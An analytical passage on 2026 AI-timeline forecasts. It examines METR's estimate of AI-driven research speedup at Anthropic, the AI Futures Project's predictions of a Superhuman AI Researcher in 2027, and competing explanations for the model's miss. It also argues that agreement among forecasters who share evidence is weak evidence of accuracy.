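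After METR's report, the AI Futures Project focused on when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the forecasters, using several methods, expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

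| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
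| Simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months. The AI Futures Model gives the earliest one partly because it includes the further speedup from automation, which most of the simple trends leave out. It also tends to start from a higher level of research taste than the straight-line method. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later because the remaining simulations had slower growth. The date from Davidson's simple model depends on the assumption that software improvements alone can produce runaway progress, which other researchers dispute.

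Keeping only the simulations that match an observation corrects the model's parameter values but doesn't change its equations. If the model underestimated AI's research taste, the matching simulations will have higher values for it and should give better forecasts. But if the model combines its factors incorrectly, the simulations that match in November may do so for the wrong reasons, and their later forecasts may be wrong again.

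### Explanations for the miss

Lifland and colleagues considered both new values and changes to the forecasting model's structure as explanations for the miss, but reached no strong conclusion. The model may have underestimated AI's research taste, which would be mainly an error in a value rather than in the structure. In the middle simulation among those that matched the observed speedup, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. The August update had mentioned preliminary results in which an Anthropic model matched experts on research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead pointed out then that the forecasting model was not using such results to predict the Automated Coder.

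The August model also used computing figures that the group had not updated since December 2025, and Halstead expected companies to spend more than those figures assumed. The figures may also have been wrong, but this is a weaker explanation for the miss because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and the 1.7-fold estimate is meant to include only the part due to AI.

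A possible structural cause is that the AI Futures Model treats labor and computing as slight complements. If companies can work around a shortage of computing better than the model assumes, it will predict too little acceleration. Multiplying labor and computing together, as Kwa does, would make such a shortage matter less, but this could equally count as changing a parameter by raising the elasticity of substitution to 1.

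The remaining possibility is that the acceleration, or AI's share of it, was measured incorrectly. If so, the model's error may be much smaller than it seemed. The skeptics focused on this possibility.

### Other readings of the same scores

OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's later speedup might have the same cause. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have started training reasoning models on a large scale later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024 to have caused it.

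On this reading, the missing factor is a change in how Anthropic trains its models, which could explain much of the acceleration without any help from AI. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. The published scores are not enough to determine how quickly the balance shifted toward AI, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

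Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for why the estimate for all developers, 1.4 times, is lower than the estimate for Anthropic alone. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tailor its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a larger model that scored far above its predecessors. METR rejected the idea that this jump alone explained the scores, but a jump followed by faster growth fits them well. In that fit, the growth rate after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the faster growth begins ten weeks later. The commenter still thinks METR is probably right about a doubling by the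 fall, with an acceleration closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026.

Adding the jump to the trend is a structural change, but it lowers the estimated speedup by only about 15 percent. Attributing the change in speed to reasoning models could lower the share of that change credited to AI far more. Hiring may also be a factor. The commenter guesses that the number of researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR named hiring among the most important causes.

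### What agreement is worth when models share factors

Suppose six forecasting methods rely on the same estimate, and a mistake in it shifts all of their dates by a typical error of 12 months. Each method also has a separate, independent error of 3 months. The six dates will usually be within a few months of one another, but the typical error of their average is

√(12² + 3²/6) = 12.1 months.

If each method had the same total error but the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to 5 months. Close agreement between methods is weak evidence that their average is accurate, because methods with a large shared error would agree just as closely.

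The November methods share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source of evidence, and most of the other trends also use data from Anthropic. In July Kwa (2026) had estimated researchers' uplift from one figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Every model he tried gave an uplift above 2, but he assumed in all of them that a line of code was worth as much as before. If AI writes longer or worse code, all of the estimates are too high. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

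The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for uplift than the surveys suggested, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modeling in her essay, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it.

Past errors provide some evidence of how closely AI forecasts are related. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Independent errors would have been more evenly divided between too fast and too slow. The record supports moving forecasts earlier, but it also means that agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence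 than it would be if their errors were independent.

The forecasts also changed quickly during 2026. The table shows the median dates that two members of the AI Futures Project gave for an Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two years earlier in less than a year, which is a good reason to keep the ranges around them wide. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Past data are noisy, and a small error in estimating how fast progress accelerates can produce a large error in the date. Mowshowitz therefore wants plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and would not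 fail if it came later.

The forecasters had allowed for some of this uncertainty. In August Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly because of unknown factors. The 80 percent ranges were June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo. An Automated Coder that arrived in the second half of 2027 would be within all three ranges, though more than two years before Lifland's median.
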